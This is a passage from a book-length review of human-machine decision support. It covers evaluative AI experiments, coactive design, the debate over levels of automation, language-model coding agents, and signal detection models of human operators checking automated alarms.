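A display leaves the user to work out what would happen next. A program that could answer the questions Woods expected of a good adviser would fill this gap. In the simulated approach where a runway change deleted the altitude restrictions, such a program would have let the pilots ask what would happen if they accepted the new runway. It could have shown that the aircraft was too high for the normal path and that the change would delete two restrictions, which the crew would have to enter again. This requires a good model of the flight computer, but the program doesn't have to work out which runway is best. A busy pilot may not think to ask, however, so the most important side effects should probably appear as warnings.

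A program can also critique a plan the user has already made, as QMR did for a proposed diagnosis. By 1983, researchers had built a program that critiqued anaesthesia plans and had adapted ONCOCIN to critique doctors' treatment plans.

Another design lets the person set limits and has the machine search within them, as in one version of a flight-planning tool tested by Philip Smith and colleagues. Air traffic researchers have developed a display that goes further and draws the limits. *Ecological Interface Design*, a study of sensor failures in air traffic control, calls it the Solution Space Diagram. The diagram maps the headings and speeds available to an aircraft and blocks out those that would bring it too close to another. The controller can choose any point in the free area and see whether a manoeuvre proposed by the machine falls inside it.

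*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these ideas with plain recommendations. In the study, 32 professional pilots decided where to land when a simulated Airbus could not reach its destination. A tablet showed a table of the surrounding airports with their runways, weather and other conditions, and the time and fuel needed to reach them. Eight pilots had only this table. Another eight had a version that ranked the airports, recommended up to three, and let pilots edit the criteria behind the ranking. A third group had no ranking but saw possible problems, such as a wet runway, highlighted in yellow and red during both normal flight and the emergency. The last group had highlights in normal flight and recommendations once something went wrong.

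In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover looked good in the table, but many other flights to Hamburg would be diverting there too, and the system didn't account for traffic. Six of the eight pilots given recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with four of those given highlights, three given the combination and one given the plain table. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant.

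The highlights may therefore have been safer than recommendations, but the table alone did best on this measure. Several airports had slightly wet runways, which the system marked in red. Pilots who judged the runways perfectly usable still found the red hard to ignore. A hint can push people towards a particular answer even when the system doesn't state one.

Withholding the answer did not slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, those with highlights decided 99 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table, and those with the combination decided 119 seconds sooner. In a medical emergency, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, a difference just short of statistical significance. Many of these pilots had already chosen an emergency airport before anything went wrong, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm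 their plan.

Editing the criteria had mixed effects. Some pilots relaxed them until the system agreed with the airport they already favoured, and took this as confirmation. One pilot could not get it to agree and reconsidered the choice. Asked what helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots mentioned the quick overview of a lot of information, which even the plain table provided. This supports representation design more than it supports the system's advice. The groups of eight were too small to rank the versions reliably.

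### Planning who can help with what

Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and colleagues set out in 2014, is a method for working out what a machine should display and which controls it needs. Its main tool is an interdependence table. To fill it in, designers divide a task into steps and ask whether each party could perform each step reliably, unreliably, only with help or not at all. They then ask whether the other party's help would be required, make the step more reliable, only save time or be impossible.

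The table below is a made-up example, simplified from the published format. In it, an operator and a walking robot have to shut a valve in a damaged plant, and the radio link between them is slow.

| Step | Robot performs it | Operator performs it remotely | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the valve | Can do it, but sometimes picks the wrong one. The operator can check. | Can do it from the camera picture. The robot can save time by marking likely valves. | Observable: which valve the robot has picked. Predictable: that it will wait for confirmation. Directable: the operator can pick another. |
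| Walk to it | Can do it, but may trip on rubble. The operator can look for hazards. | Cannot control each foot over a slow link. | Observable: the ground ahead. Predictable: the next few footsteps. Directable: the operator can move a footstep. |
| Grip the handle | Needs help to tell the handle from the pipe behind it. | Needs the robot's software to coordinate the joints of the arm. | Observable: the hand and handle in three dimensions. Predictable: a preview of the arm's path. Directable: the operator can move the target. |
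| Turn it until it shuts | Can do it, but may not notice its grip slipping. The operator can watch for this. | Can do it slowly. The robot can limit the force. | Observable: force and angle. Predictable: where it will stop. Directable: the operator can stop or reverse it. |

The row for gripping the handle shows how the method differs from assigning each step to whoever does it better. Neither party can grip the handle alone, but the table suggests a way to do it together. The operator drags a drawing of the handle onto the camera picture, the software plans the arm's movement, and the operator checks the preview before the arm moves. This is cheaper than improving the robot's vision, which might take an engineer a year. The table also shows which steps have fallbacks. If the robot keeps picking the wrong valve, the operator can take over that step, provided the designers have built the controls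 for it. Walking has no such fallback, so money for improving the robot's own abilities is better spent there.

Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used coactive design in a robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Robots had to do jobs such as opening doors and turning valves after an imagined disaster. The team won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the 2015 final, ahead of every other team with the same model of robot. These results are encouraging, but it is unclear how much coactive design contributed, because the teams also wrote their own software for walking and balance, and nobody ran the same robot with and without coactive design.

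The table depends on the designers' estimates of what each party can do, and those abilities can change during the work. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) makes a similar objection to older lists of what people and machines do best. It argues that ability depends on local circumstances that nobody can fully predict, and that people in real teams step in and out of each other's roles. An interdependence table allows for such changes better than the lists do because it includes more than one way to do a step. But if smoke blocks the camera, the operator can no longer check the robot's choice of valve, and the table is wrong until somebody revises it.

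### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) returned to the problem Woods had raised with expert systems. By then, most research on AI decision aids studied systems that gave people a recommendation, and tried to improve how people used it by adding explanations, with mixed results. Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the machine offers evidence for and against the hypotheses the person wants to consider and doesn't necessarily recommend one.

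His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most plausible. The doctor selects one, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The program lists the evidence for it, including the lesion's colour, its position on the back and occasional bleeding. It also lists the evidence against it, including an asymmetric shape and a recent change in colour. The doctor can then look at the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

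Miller based this design on a theory of sensemaking by Klein and colleagues, in which experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely explanations and then look for evidence about each. He also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly adopted an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. A machine that can produce such evidence on request should suit people who work this way.

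The first controlled test came from Miller's own group. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their program measured the weight of each piece of evidence as

weight = log [ P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false) ].

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 15% of the others. Excellent construction is four times as likely in a high-priced house, so its weight is positive. If 20% of high-priced houses are old, compared with 50% of the others, the ratio for age is 0.4, so its weight is negative. Adding the logarithms of the two ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, which gives 1.6. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds rise from 1:2 to 1.6:2, or a probability of about 44%. The calculation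 treats construction and age as independent, which they may not be.

One group saw the program's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. The second group made slightly better judgements, with a Brier score (the squared error of people's stated probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.27 compared with 0.29. When the program was wrong, 53% of the second group's answers matched its answer, compared with 74% in the first group. When it was right, the second group departed from its answer more often, in 24% of cases compared with 18%. The two groups took about the same time.

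However, the researchers chose the houses so that the program was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Going by the unrounded figures, people who got evidence instead of an answer lost 6.6 percentage points of accuracy on the houses where the program was right. They gained at most 20.6 points where it was wrong, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. If these rates stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the program was right about 76% of the time, but people may treat a more reliable program differently. The evidence could also mislead people. For one house it pointed clearly to a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

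*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a null result. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The four were drawn from a set of 20 individuals, 15 of whom the model classified correctly. Participants with evaluative AI could click to see the evidence on each side. Their average Brier score was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for those who got only a recommendation and 0.20 for those with no help, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants with evaluative AI took about 52 seconds per individual, compared with 41 for those with a recommendation.

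Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. When describing how they had decided, participants who had no AI mentioned an average of about three of the individual's characteristics, while those who used evaluative AI mentioned fewer than two. Miller had acknowledged the risk that people who ignore explanations would ignore evidence too. With four judgements per person, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign that the design made people think harder.

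Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy scores might not reveal. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between designs. They then used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguished true themes from false ones and how much evidence they required before saying yes. For example, a person who accepts 70% of true themes and 30% of false ones distinguishes them about as well as a person who accepts 80% and 42%, but the second person requires less evidence to say yes.

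People who saw recommendations had lower thresholds for saying yes than people with no AI. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people with no AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and it could matter a great deal if saying yes means accusing a suspect. But the unaided participants were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved people closer to a neutral threshold. Whether the shift is harmful depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed suspect. The participants were members of the public, so the finding that knowledge of the task gave no protection may not apply to professionals.

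The strongest evidence on professionals concerns a related design. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid. A panel of specialists had already rated every possible choice.

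Physicians given a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those given options to consider, 43% for those given options to avoid and 47% for unaided decisions. Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was significant. The result is surprising because physicians who always followed the recommendations would have been right only 32% of the time. When the advice was bad, many physicians chose a similar but better treatment. A few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and most of these had seen a single recommendation.

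Woods had worried that a machine's answer would narrow the user's thinking. In this experiment, the answer sometimes gave a skilled person something specific to improve on, much as Rudolph's best trainees improved on their first idea. But the physicians also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did, whether or not it was good. The experiment doesn't test evaluative AI directly, because a list of options contains no evidence for or against them. But it counts against the assumption that less prescriptive advice is automatically better for experts.

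Another compromise is to ask for the person's own opinion before giving the answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, but the overall difference was not significant. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

### The cost in time and study

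Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence and 28.9 when they got a recommendation. The extra 20 seconds hardly matter for a weekly decision, but they would add more than five hours of work a day in an office that makes 1,000 such decisions daily. Miller recommends evaluative AI mainly for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore the options. He also expects people to like it less than a simple recommendation because it requires more effort.

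The greater effort often comes before anyone uses the design. A developer can train a program to predict house prices from past sales without meeting an estate agent. But designers have to find out what people need to know, what they can do and where they get into trouble before they can draw a useful water balance or fill in an interdependence table. They have to repeat much of this for the next workplace. Testing is also demanding. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month comparison of two displays for DURESS. A Canadian and international research programme on ecological displays for part of a nuclear plant needed a full simulator and six licensed crews.

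Language models reduce some of the work of building special interfaces, because a doctor can ask a model for arguments for and against a diagnosis, or for the side effects of a plan. But she has to know what to ask, and the model may not have the facts that matter on her ward.

A small study of the work can also mislead designers. Before their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked four airline pilots where they would divert if a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The pilots said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or turn back to Tenerife, because they preferred to stay in Europe. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer.

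## The dispute over levels of automation and claims of autonomy

Designers who use coactive design work out how a person and a machine can help each other with each step of a task. Many engineers start with the simpler question of how much of the task the machine should do. An older tradition in human factors has tried to put the answer on a scale of levels of automation. Carmakers use such a scale when they describe a car as having "Level 2" driving automation.

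### From a list to a scale

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. People were listed as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were listed as better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The obvious way to use the list is to give each task to whichever is listed as better at it. The report compared people with "present-day" machines, which left room for the entries to change.

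In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots at MIT, replaced the either-or choice with ten levels of automation. In the version most later writers use, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking. It informs the person afterwards in every case at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

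A machine can do a lot of one part of a task and very little of another. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided tasks into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. In their method, a designer tries out a combination of levels and considers how it would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how harmful a wrong action would be, and revises the levels.

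In this model, the level of automation in an oracle-style aid such as INTERNIST-1 varies by function. It is low for gathering information, because the physician examines the patient and types in the findings, and high for analysis. For the decision, the aid is at level 4 when it names one disease and level 3 when it lists several. It is at the lowest level for action, because the physician gives the treatment.

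Parasuraman and his co-authors supported heavily automating the first two stages if the machine was reliable. But they advised a low or moderate level of automation for decisions where an error would be serious and conditions could change in ways nobody had anticipated. People who did not make a decision themselves are less likely to notice that the facts behind it have changed, and they get less practice at deciding. They accepted a high level for routine decisions with little at stake. Woods would have given a hospital much the same advice, to help physicians see the patient's condition and be slower to give them a diagnosis.

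However, the scale misses some distinctions that mattered to Woods. The two programs for tracing organs rank at about the same level because both suggest a boundary for the anatomist to approve, but she can steer only one of them. QMR's critique of a doctor's own diagnosis has no obvious place on the scale, because at every level above the first the computer supplies the options.

### The attack on lists and levels

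In their 2002 article *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Sidney Dekker and Woods wrote that lists of what people and machines each do better rest on the substitution myth, the false assumption that people and machines have fixed strengths a designer can combine like parts. They argued that the ten levels and four stages have the same fault because they describe how much work moves to the machine but not how the remaining work changes. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together.

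The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), written by a task force of advisers to the Secretary of Defense, made a similar argument. The Pentagon had funded many studies of "levels of autonomy", and the task force recommended abandoning the idea. It found that the levels drew attention to the computer at the expense of its collaboration with the operator, and implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission. A drone may fly itself between two points while one person steers its camera and another decides whether to fire. No single level describes this arrangement, which may also change when the drone turns for home.

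The Defense Science Board task force proposed that designers examine each design from three angles. They would consider who needs to coordinate, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, how the division of work changes between mission phases and after a surprise, and what trade-offs the design makes. For example, a planner tuned to expected conditions gives more precise results in those conditions but is more brittle outside them. The task force thought the military was underusing proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, and it did not want less automation.

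Its report cites Woods and Hollnagel and lists five trade-offs that closely resemble those Robert Hoffman and Woods had published the year before, so it was not an independent check on the school's ideas. It does show that people responsible for buying and using such machines found the ideas useful.

### Seven myths

Woods and three colleagues followed up the task force's findings a year later. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), rejected seven beliefs:

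1. *Autonomy is a single thing.* The word can mean self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine manages without help, or self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do, because a failure would have been so expensive.
2. *Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning development.* A machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness, so it is often unclear which of two machines is at the higher level.
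3. *Autonomy is a component.* A buyer can't simply add it to a vehicle, because it depends on the machine, the work and the situation together.
4. *"Autonomous systems" are autonomous.* A home thermostat manages well by itself until somebody installs it outdoors in Antarctica. Even a Navy SEAL depends on a team.
5. *Full autonomy removes the need for collaboration.* A colleague who does every task perfectly but can't coordinate is a burden when goals keep shifting.
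6. *Machines simply replace people or multiply what they can do.* This is the substitution myth. A household robot, for instance, leaves its owner with the new work of setting goals and checking progress.
7. *Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.* Bradshaw and colleagues thought it barely possible. They also cited the "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, so people end up no less busy.

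Some of these are easy to refute, since few engineers would say that full autonomy is *always* desirable. The distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness is the most useful part of the article, because it separates two opposite mistakes. An organisation can trust a machine with more freedom than its abilities justify, or it can restrict a capable machine too much and get less use from it, as NASA may have done with the rovers. Even when a machine's freedom matches its abilities, it still needs to be observable.

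### Doyle's Catch

A machine may look more self-sufficient in a demonstration than it is at work. In a 2016 article on the risks of autonomy, Woods called this problem Doyle's Catch, after the control theorist John Doyle. Simulation and prototyping tools are now good enough that engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they simplify the conditions enough. A system in the field must also handle everything they left out, and making it robust enough to do so is usually most of the work.

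Suppose a company shows a delivery drone landing a parcel on a marked square in an empty field. A real street has gusts of wind, washing lines, dogs and weak satellite signals. The engineers can add a sensor or a rule for each of these, but the additions interact. If one rule makes the drone fly under a washing line and another makes it climb when it loses its signal, it may climb into the line. The finished system is therefore much more complicated than the prototype and can fail in ways the prototype could not.

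Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, argued that machines struggle outside demonstrations because they are "literal-minded", an idea he took from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A literal-minded machine can't tell whether its model of the world matches its actual situation. It may do what would be right in a different situation, and a person has to notice the mismatch. Woods also mocked the recurring hope that a little more technology will be enough this time.

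Doyle's Catch is a good warning against buying a system on the strength of a demonstration, but a buyer can't use it to predict how long the gap between demonstration and working product will last. In 2015, a Google prototype drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car. Engineers took another five years to close the gap well enough for the project, by then called Waymo, to open its driverless taxi service.

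### The defence of levels

David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had published their own ten-level scale in 1999, both answered the critics in 2018. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises their defence. They argued that levels give a definite meaning to vague terms such as "semi-autonomous" and give designers a systematic way to work out how automation will affect workload, awareness and performance. They added that the level can change during the work, so using a scale doesn't commit anyone to a fixed division of labour. They also argued that designers can't avoid choosing a level. The designer of a drug pump, for example, has to decide whether it changes the dose by itself, changes it only after a person approves, or only sounds an alarm.

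The level of automation can change during operation. In fighter aircraft, the US Air Force's system for avoiding collisions with the ground leaves the flying to the pilot until a crash is imminent, then takes control. The National Academies committee notes that the system has been credited with saving several lives, though pilots may become complacent. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as only one of the designer's choices, along with which functions to automate and when.

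The claim about prediction has some experimental support. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people worked by hand or with one of four degrees of automation, which then failed. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* reports that full automation gave the worst results. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation helps while it works but tends to make matters worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

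In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such results apply to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. The researchers considered these four together with their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. As automation increased, performance of routine tasks improved in one of the five studies, declined in another and showed no consistent trend in three. Four of the studies measured awareness, which showed no trend in three and rose with automation among the nuclear operators, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Five studies are too few to show that levels of automation have no effect on experts, but they give a designer little basis for predicting an effect.

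Practitioners' experience is mixed too. Kaber cited the carmakers' scale as evidence that levels are useful. But Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines wrote rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that don't fit a single ranked scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

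The National Academies committee nevertheless wrote that Kaber and Endsley had refuted the critics. Endsley chaired the committee, so this was not really an outside judgment, although the members also included Emilie Roth, Woods's co-author on the contrast between prostheses and instruments. "Refuted" is too strong, because the two replies answer the charge that levels must be fixed but don't supply the missing evidence from skilled work. The committee's practical advice was closer to the school's position. It expected AI that improves people's understanding of a situation to be the most useful and the least likely to leave them unprepared. Middle levels of automation kept people better informed than full automation did, but generally not well enough to take over when the automation failed. The committee also described methods for analysing interdependence as promising, including those from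 the developers of coactive design.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Both expect people to lose track of a machine that does everything, and both accept that the division of work can vary by function and over time. Even the Defense Science Board, in a passage quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, partly blamed readers for often mistaking Sheridan's levels for steps of increasing difficulty for developers. This objection applies to using the scale as a development plan, which Parasuraman and his co-authors didn't propose.

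Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, recommends using both levels of automation and coactive design. A designer would first use levels to sketch possible divisions of work, then use coactive design to settle the details and test prototypes.

Researchers still dispute whether designers can infer anything reliable about how skilled people will perform from the level of automation. Kaber wants more detailed descriptions of what happens at each level, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thinks that refining the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept itself is faulty and that more detail won't help. Sheridan, who introduced the idea of levels, now partly shares their doubts. In a comment quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework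 in automated vehicles*, he doubts that dividing functions between people and machines can become a science, and expects the design of large systems to keep depending mostly on experience, art and trial and error.

The evidence favours a modest use of levels of automation. Designers can use them to describe what the person and the machine may each do, and as a reminder that someone who has been left out of a task will be slow to take it over again. But they are a poor substitute for testing a particular design with the people who will use it.

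### Agents that finish the job alone

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote when machines that worked alone mostly did narrow jobs. In 2026, language-model agents often complete programming tasks without human intervention that would take a skilled person a day or more. For example, an agent can work overnight from a programmer's description of a bug and produce a tested fix.

The school's predictions about machine ability have proved the least accurate of its claims. Bradshaw and colleagues expected even the brightest machine agents to remain limited in the generality of their reasoning for the foreseeable future, and thought it obvious that tasks needing sophisticated judgement couldn't be shifted to machines. A single model can now repair software, compare two contracts and work on a mathematical proof. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) treated the claim that computers would match and even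 surpass human-like reasoning as a sign of unbridled enthusiasm, but in programming and mathematics the enthusiasts were closer to the truth. Machines can now also do much of what Fitts's list assigned to humans, including perceiving patterns and recalling relevant facts.

Whether full autonomy is "barely possible" depends on what "full autonomy" means. If it means competence in every task and situation, no machine has it, but neither does any person, as Bradshaw and colleagues themselves pointed out, so the claim is hard to dispute but not very informative. If it means finishing a substantial job without help, agents have it for many jobs, and the claim was wrong.

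The need for collaboration has shrunk more than the school expected, at least for self-contained jobs with a clear test of success. Much of the remaining collaboration happens at the beginning and the end, when the programmer explains what is wanted and reviews the result. The law of stretched systems could still apply. A manager who learns that a repair takes an hour may ask for eight a day, leaving the programmer with eight unfamiliar repairs to review.

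The distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness remains useful. Users of coding agents have to decide how much freedom to give a capable machine, just as NASA did with its rovers. They might let an agent run tests freely and report afterwards, make it ask before installing software, and keep it out of the customer database altogether. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the agent is at level 7 for the tests and level 5 for the installation, so it has no single level, as the Defense Science Board argued. But each permission is a level that somebody has to choose, as Kaber and Endsley said about design.

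Doyle's Catch also applies to these agents. A benchmark usually gives an agent a well-defined problem and an automatic test, while a company's software has requirements that nobody wrote down. An agent might fix a fault and pass every test, but change a date format that the payroll department's spreadsheet relies on. This is literal-mindedness in Woods's sense, because the repair would have been right for a company without that spreadsheet. Unlike the machines he had in mind, the agent can search for other uses of the date before changing it, or ask. It can discover some of the unwritten requirements itself, provided it checks and has permission to see the payroll files.

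## Can people catch a wrong answer from a machine?

At most levels of automation, a person still has to notice when the machine is wrong. In 1985 Woods and the psychologist Robert Sorkin worked out mathematically when a human check on a machine helps and when it does harm. Experiments with technicians, pilots and nurses have since given some idea of how well people check.

### Two detectors in series

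In many control rooms and cockpits, an automatic monitor sounds an alarm when it detects a possible fault, and a person then examines the evidence and confirms or dismisses the alarm. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated this arrangement as two imperfect detectors in series. The detectors' errors may be partly correlated, since a faulty gauge can give both a false reading.

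The model uses signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller later applied to their word puzzles. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, count it among the theory's advantages that it can score a person, a machine or the two together on the same scale. The usual measure of how well a detector distinguishes faults from normal readings is

d′ = z(share of faults detected) − z(share of normal readings that cause an alarm)

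The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 95% into about 1.64 and 5% into about −1.64. A detector that can't tell faults from normal readings at all has a d′ of 0.

A hypothetical monitor detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm for 5% of normal readings, so its d′ is about 3.3. An operator checks only its alarms. If she confirms 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones, the pair detects 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of faults and gives false alarms for 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of normal readings. Their d′ is about 3.4, slightly better than the monitor's. If she confirms only 60% of the true alarms and still confirms 20% of the false ones, the pair detects 57% of faults and d′ falls to about 2.5, which is worse than the monitor alone.

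Even with the careful operator, the pair misses 14.5% of faults, nearly three times as many as the monitor alone. Missing more faults to reduce false alarms may be worthwhile if each false alarm shuts down a factory and most faults are minor, but not if a missed fault can kill somebody. The operator also can't catch the faults the monitor misses, because she looks only when it sounds an alarm.

An operator might confirm so few true alarms because there are too many false ones. Faults are usually rare. If 100 of 10,000 readings are faults, this monitor sounds 590 alarms, and only 95 of them are real. A designer could make it stricter, with false alarms for only 1% of normal readings. With the same d′ of 3.3, it would then detect about 83% of faults. It would miss more faults by itself, but it would sound only 182 alarms. The table assumes that this leaves the operator enough time to check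 them carefully.

| | Alarms to check | Faults confirmed, out of 100 | False alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor, careful operator | 590 | 86 | 99 |
| Sensitive monitor, overloaded operator | 590 | 57 | 99 |
| Stricter monitor, careful operator | 182 | 75 | 20 |

If a sensitive monitor would overload the operator, the operator and monitor together catch more faults when the monitor is stricter. Sorkin and Woods argued that designers usually choose the setting that gives the monitor alone the best detection and false-alarm rates, which is not the best setting for the two together. They thought designers could get large improvements by accounting for the operator's workload.

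Woods concluded from such models that people should treat a machine's output as evidence, like a witness's testimony, instead of as a solution to accept or reject. The evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased towards one answer, even if it is a sensitive detector. About one in six alarms from the sensitive monitor is real, compared with nearly half of those from the stricter one, so each alarm from the stricter monitor is stronger evidence. A user in the double bind, who always accepts or always rejects the machine's answer, is no longer weighing the evidence.

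The model shows what follows from a given rate of checking errors. Only studies of people at work can measure those rates and test whether the machine's answer changes them.

### Technicians and a troubleshooting program

Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and Woods published one of the first such studies in 1987. Technicians diagnosed faults in electromechanical equipment with the help of an expert system. The technicians varied in experience and in how much they had used the system, and the faults varied in difficulty. The system's designers expected each session to follow a simple path of questions and answers to a diagnosis.

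Most sessions left this path at some point. Some situations were outside the program's competence, and others involved special conditions. The technicians also had to recover from mistakes, both their own and the program's, and deal with instructions that didn't specify enough. For example, an instruction to measure the voltage at "the connector" is ambiguous if the device has two. A technician who understands what the measurement is for can choose the right one. A technician who doesn't may enter an accurate reading from the wrong connector, and the program will use it without detecting the error.

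Technicians who took an active part did better than those who passively carried out the program's instructions. The active ones used what they knew about the device, guessed the purpose of each request and noticed when the program had gone off track. The passive ones gathered data, which was the job the designers had given them.

This supports Woods's view that users need to follow a machine's work as it happens. But the researchers did not randomly assign technicians to be active or passive. The active ones may have been better troubleshooters who would have done better even without the program. The study is more convincing as evidence that a program's instructions rarely cover everything that happens in a repair.

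### Thirty pilots and a bad route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a more controlled test. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used one of three versions of a tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version.

In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route on a weather map, and the computer worked out the time, fuel and best altitudes. The second version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third could do both, and it also proposed its own route as soon as it detected a problem with the original.

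Each pilot worked through four cases. The researchers chose one of them, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. A western route was more reasonable, but the computer would find it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

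One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of those who could request a route and four of those who received one automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large between two groups of ten would arise about 30% of the time.

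The pilots' behavior before choosing is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the computer's suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch and three of those who could request a route, so they weren't accepting the suggestion blindly. Several of them drew up the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's suggestion without examining its risks as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. Layton and colleagues concluded that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation to help a designer.

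The statistically stronger result came from a case where the computer's suggestion was acceptable. On a flight from the Portland area towards Chicago, all 30 pilots went north of a line of storms. In each group that had computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Among the pilots who could only sketch their own routes, two chose the same route and six stayed farther from the storms.

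Layton and colleagues attributed much of this difference to how sketching works. To draw a route one leg at a time, a pilot had to zoom in on the point where the flight could turn south, close to the storm. Seeing it there led pilots to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than forecast. Most pilots who were given a finished route viewed it on the national map, where it looked fine. The researchers had predicted in general terms that suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't realised this would happen on the Portland flight.

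### The cost of sketching

The pilots did not always plan better when they did the work themselves. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, four of the ten who could only sketch routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes, 19 went north.

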